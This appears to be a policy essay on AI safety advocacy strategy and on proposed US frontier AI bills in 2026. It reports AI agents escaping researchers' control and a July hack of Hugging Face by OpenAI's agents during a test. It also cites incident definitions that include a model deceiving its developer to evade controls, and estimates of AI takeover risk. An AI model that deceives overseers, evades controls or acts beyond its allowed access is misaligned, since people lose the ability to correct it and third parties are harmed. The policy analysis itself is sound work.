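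Some campaigners hope to turn anger about familiar harms into support for frontier safety. They can point to Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm online, and her father's campaign helped build support for the act, which also covers many other harms. An AI law that began with child safety could likewise set up testing and incident reporting, which a regulator might later extend to severe risks. The overlap may be small, because testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether it can hack into a bank.

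The best evidence that such a coalition is possible is a letter to the Senate's leaders, published in September by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which works mainly on AI catastrophes. They nevertheless warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Their main demands were that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors evaluate the models, and that states remain free to go further than Congress.

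Leicht argues that the coalition that beat the moratorium agrees little about what should be done. The letter is only partial evidence against this, because it leaves open what the standards should contain and shows only what the organisations' leaders think. Their members may care much more about children or consumer fraud.

Public attention can also stay on familiar harms. According to *The current bottleneck*, the G7 group of rich democracies made child safety its main priority among AI risks at its last meeting. Its ministers mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in their declaration, but not loss of control of AI.

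### Work inside ministries and international bodies

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues that the debate over public campaigns overlooks much of the work that matters. He co-founded CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, and says about 70% of its work is invisible, mostly private memos and letters to individual policymakers. An adviser gains an official's trust by helping for weeks or months with whatever the official is working on. The official may then call the adviser with a question about severe risks.

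A UNESCO working group's draft report on "red lines" for AI covered unacceptable uses of AI by people but not unacceptable behaviour by AI systems. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, which the group added. CeSIA also helped add questions about whistleblower protection to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies.

Charbel-Raphael would rather brief the two or three people who matter in the French executive than try to persuade the whole parliament. He accepts that legislators matter more elsewhere, citing Scott Wiener's important role in passing California's SB 53. But laws leave a lot to the executive. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover military AI or models that a developer uses only internally.

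The White House has also moved faster than Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Several bills with similar requirements had not yet become law.

This kind of advisory work is hard to evaluate because outsiders rarely see the memos and can't tell whether an official would have made the same decision anyway. Advisers may also overrate their own influence. Charbel-Raphael partly accepts a colleague's objection that press coverage and public pressure made officials willing to listen. He also warns that access can disappear after an election, and that insiders mostly have to propose things officials already find acceptable. Even a successful memo may lead only to an unenforceable declaration.

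*The current bottleneck*, also from CeSIA, distinguishes between persuading policymakers that the danger is real and making it politically damaging for them to do nothing. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But it finds only about three who push for safety even when it does them some harm. Private briefings could probably enlarge the first group, but voters would probably have to reward politicians who take that risk for the second to grow.

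Public attention may matter again after a law passes. *The current bottleneck* argues that without public attention, companies might face no meaningful penalties under the AI Act even if they plainly fail to comply. This is a problem for Leicht's view, since a precise law that experts negotiated quietly does little if regulators face no pressure to enforce it.

### Leicht's answer to the democratic objection

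Leicht's plan would keep voters out of some important decisions for a while, and he admits that this troubles him. He argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and then let the public judge the result. He would give them at least until the 2028 presidential election approaches.

He is right that a democracy does not need a public campaign over every bill. On 19 November, three members of Congress published the outline of a safety bill, the SAFE AI Act, and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Few voters probably noticed, but anyone who did could object.

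However, voters can only judge a record they can see. The government has withheld its framework for testing models before release, and the public learned about Anthropic's draft from a leak. An election in 2028 also can't undo a catastrophe that a model causes in 2027. Leicht also goes beyond asking for patience, because he suggests spending money to steer politicians away from the subject. The industry's super PAC already does something similar with advertisements that never mention AI. The delay he proposes is easier to defend when the negotiators publish their drafts and a later Congress can reverse the result.

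### What members of Congress have proposed

Legislation in Congress partly tests whether public attention leads to crude policy. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Five proposals are most relevant to the dispute over strategy.

| Proposal | Main risk | Precision | Sponsors | Progress by early December 2026 |
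|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Harm from rapid AI development, as well as local costs | Low, since it restricts buildings instead of models | Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Low, with a broad list of banned traits | Sanders and Greg Casar | Introduced in September, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Severe harm from frontier models, including very fast self-improvement | High, though officials would set the standards | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
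| MONITOR Act | Severe harm from frontier models | Fairly high, with approval before release | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced in December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Severe harm from frontier models | High on reporting, but no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Not law |

Leicht's main example of how attention affects policy is the moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. He thinks it is a poor version of a bad idea, that it has almost no chance of passing, and that even sympathetic people defend it only as a way to "send a message". He wishes safety advocates had offered them well-tested ideas about workers and redistribution. But he also thinks this wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, so attention may not explain why the proposal was crude.

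The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with the danger more directly. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* also argued that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

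The other three proposals are much more detailed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the original FRONTIER Act of July, none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The main frontier bills became stronger between July and December, while public anger about AI became more visible. This is some evidence against the view that attention makes policy worse. But voters were mostly angry about data centres and prices, and few were reading clauses about model evaluations. The drafters may have benefited both from public demand for action and from being able to work out the details with little public attention. Nobody has yet tested whether such a bill would stay precise through a political fight that many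 voters followed.

The sponsors mostly cite incidents and expert warnings. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote about researchers losing control of AI agents and about four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers. Beyer also mentioned recent incidents and expert warnings. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with a specific proposal to add language on containing AI models to the bill.

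None of the three bills has become law. The original FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, where it was referred in July. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new version. In the Senate, members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September. In December, Hashim and colleagues still described the SAFE AI Act, a House draft with one Republican backer, as the only bipartisan bill.

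*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had almost unanimously passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which addressed the subject that had drawn the most public anger. That act later stalled in the Senate, and it would have done nothing about dangerous models.

States have passed more laws on frontier safety than Congress has. Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York passed their laws without frontier safety becoming a leading issue for voters, so a mass campaign is not always necessary, at least for fairly modest rules.

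Federal bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### How far the bills would reduce severe risk

Hashim and colleagues argue that the SAFE AI Act would do the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use addresses Leicht's worry that strict release rules would lead companies to keep their best models in-house. It would also cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or organisations.

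The bill would also let CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban is close to what Casar now wants, so the loudest and the most detailed proposals are partly aimed at the same danger.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But this requirement would not by itself cover models that developers keep for their own use. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would also leave testing to independent organisations instead of government staff, so their effectiveness would depend heavily on whether those organisations were willing to upset the companies they check.

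The FRONTIER Act would mainly help officials learn about problems early. In the July version, developers had to report a "critical safety incident", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines as any of four things:

- someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
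- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed for this, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the second of these requires any harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. Leicht wants this kind of precision, which a short public campaign would be unlikely to produce. But *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that officials could see much more under the July version than they could act on. That version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

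Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028. Developers could release several generations of models before then.

A national law also can't bind developers in other countries. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies continue to make only small efforts to prevent it, and about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He has since reduced his estimate of the difference, and such numbers are largely guesswork. His 7% estimate depends on a treaty with real enforcement, which none of the five proposals would create on its own.
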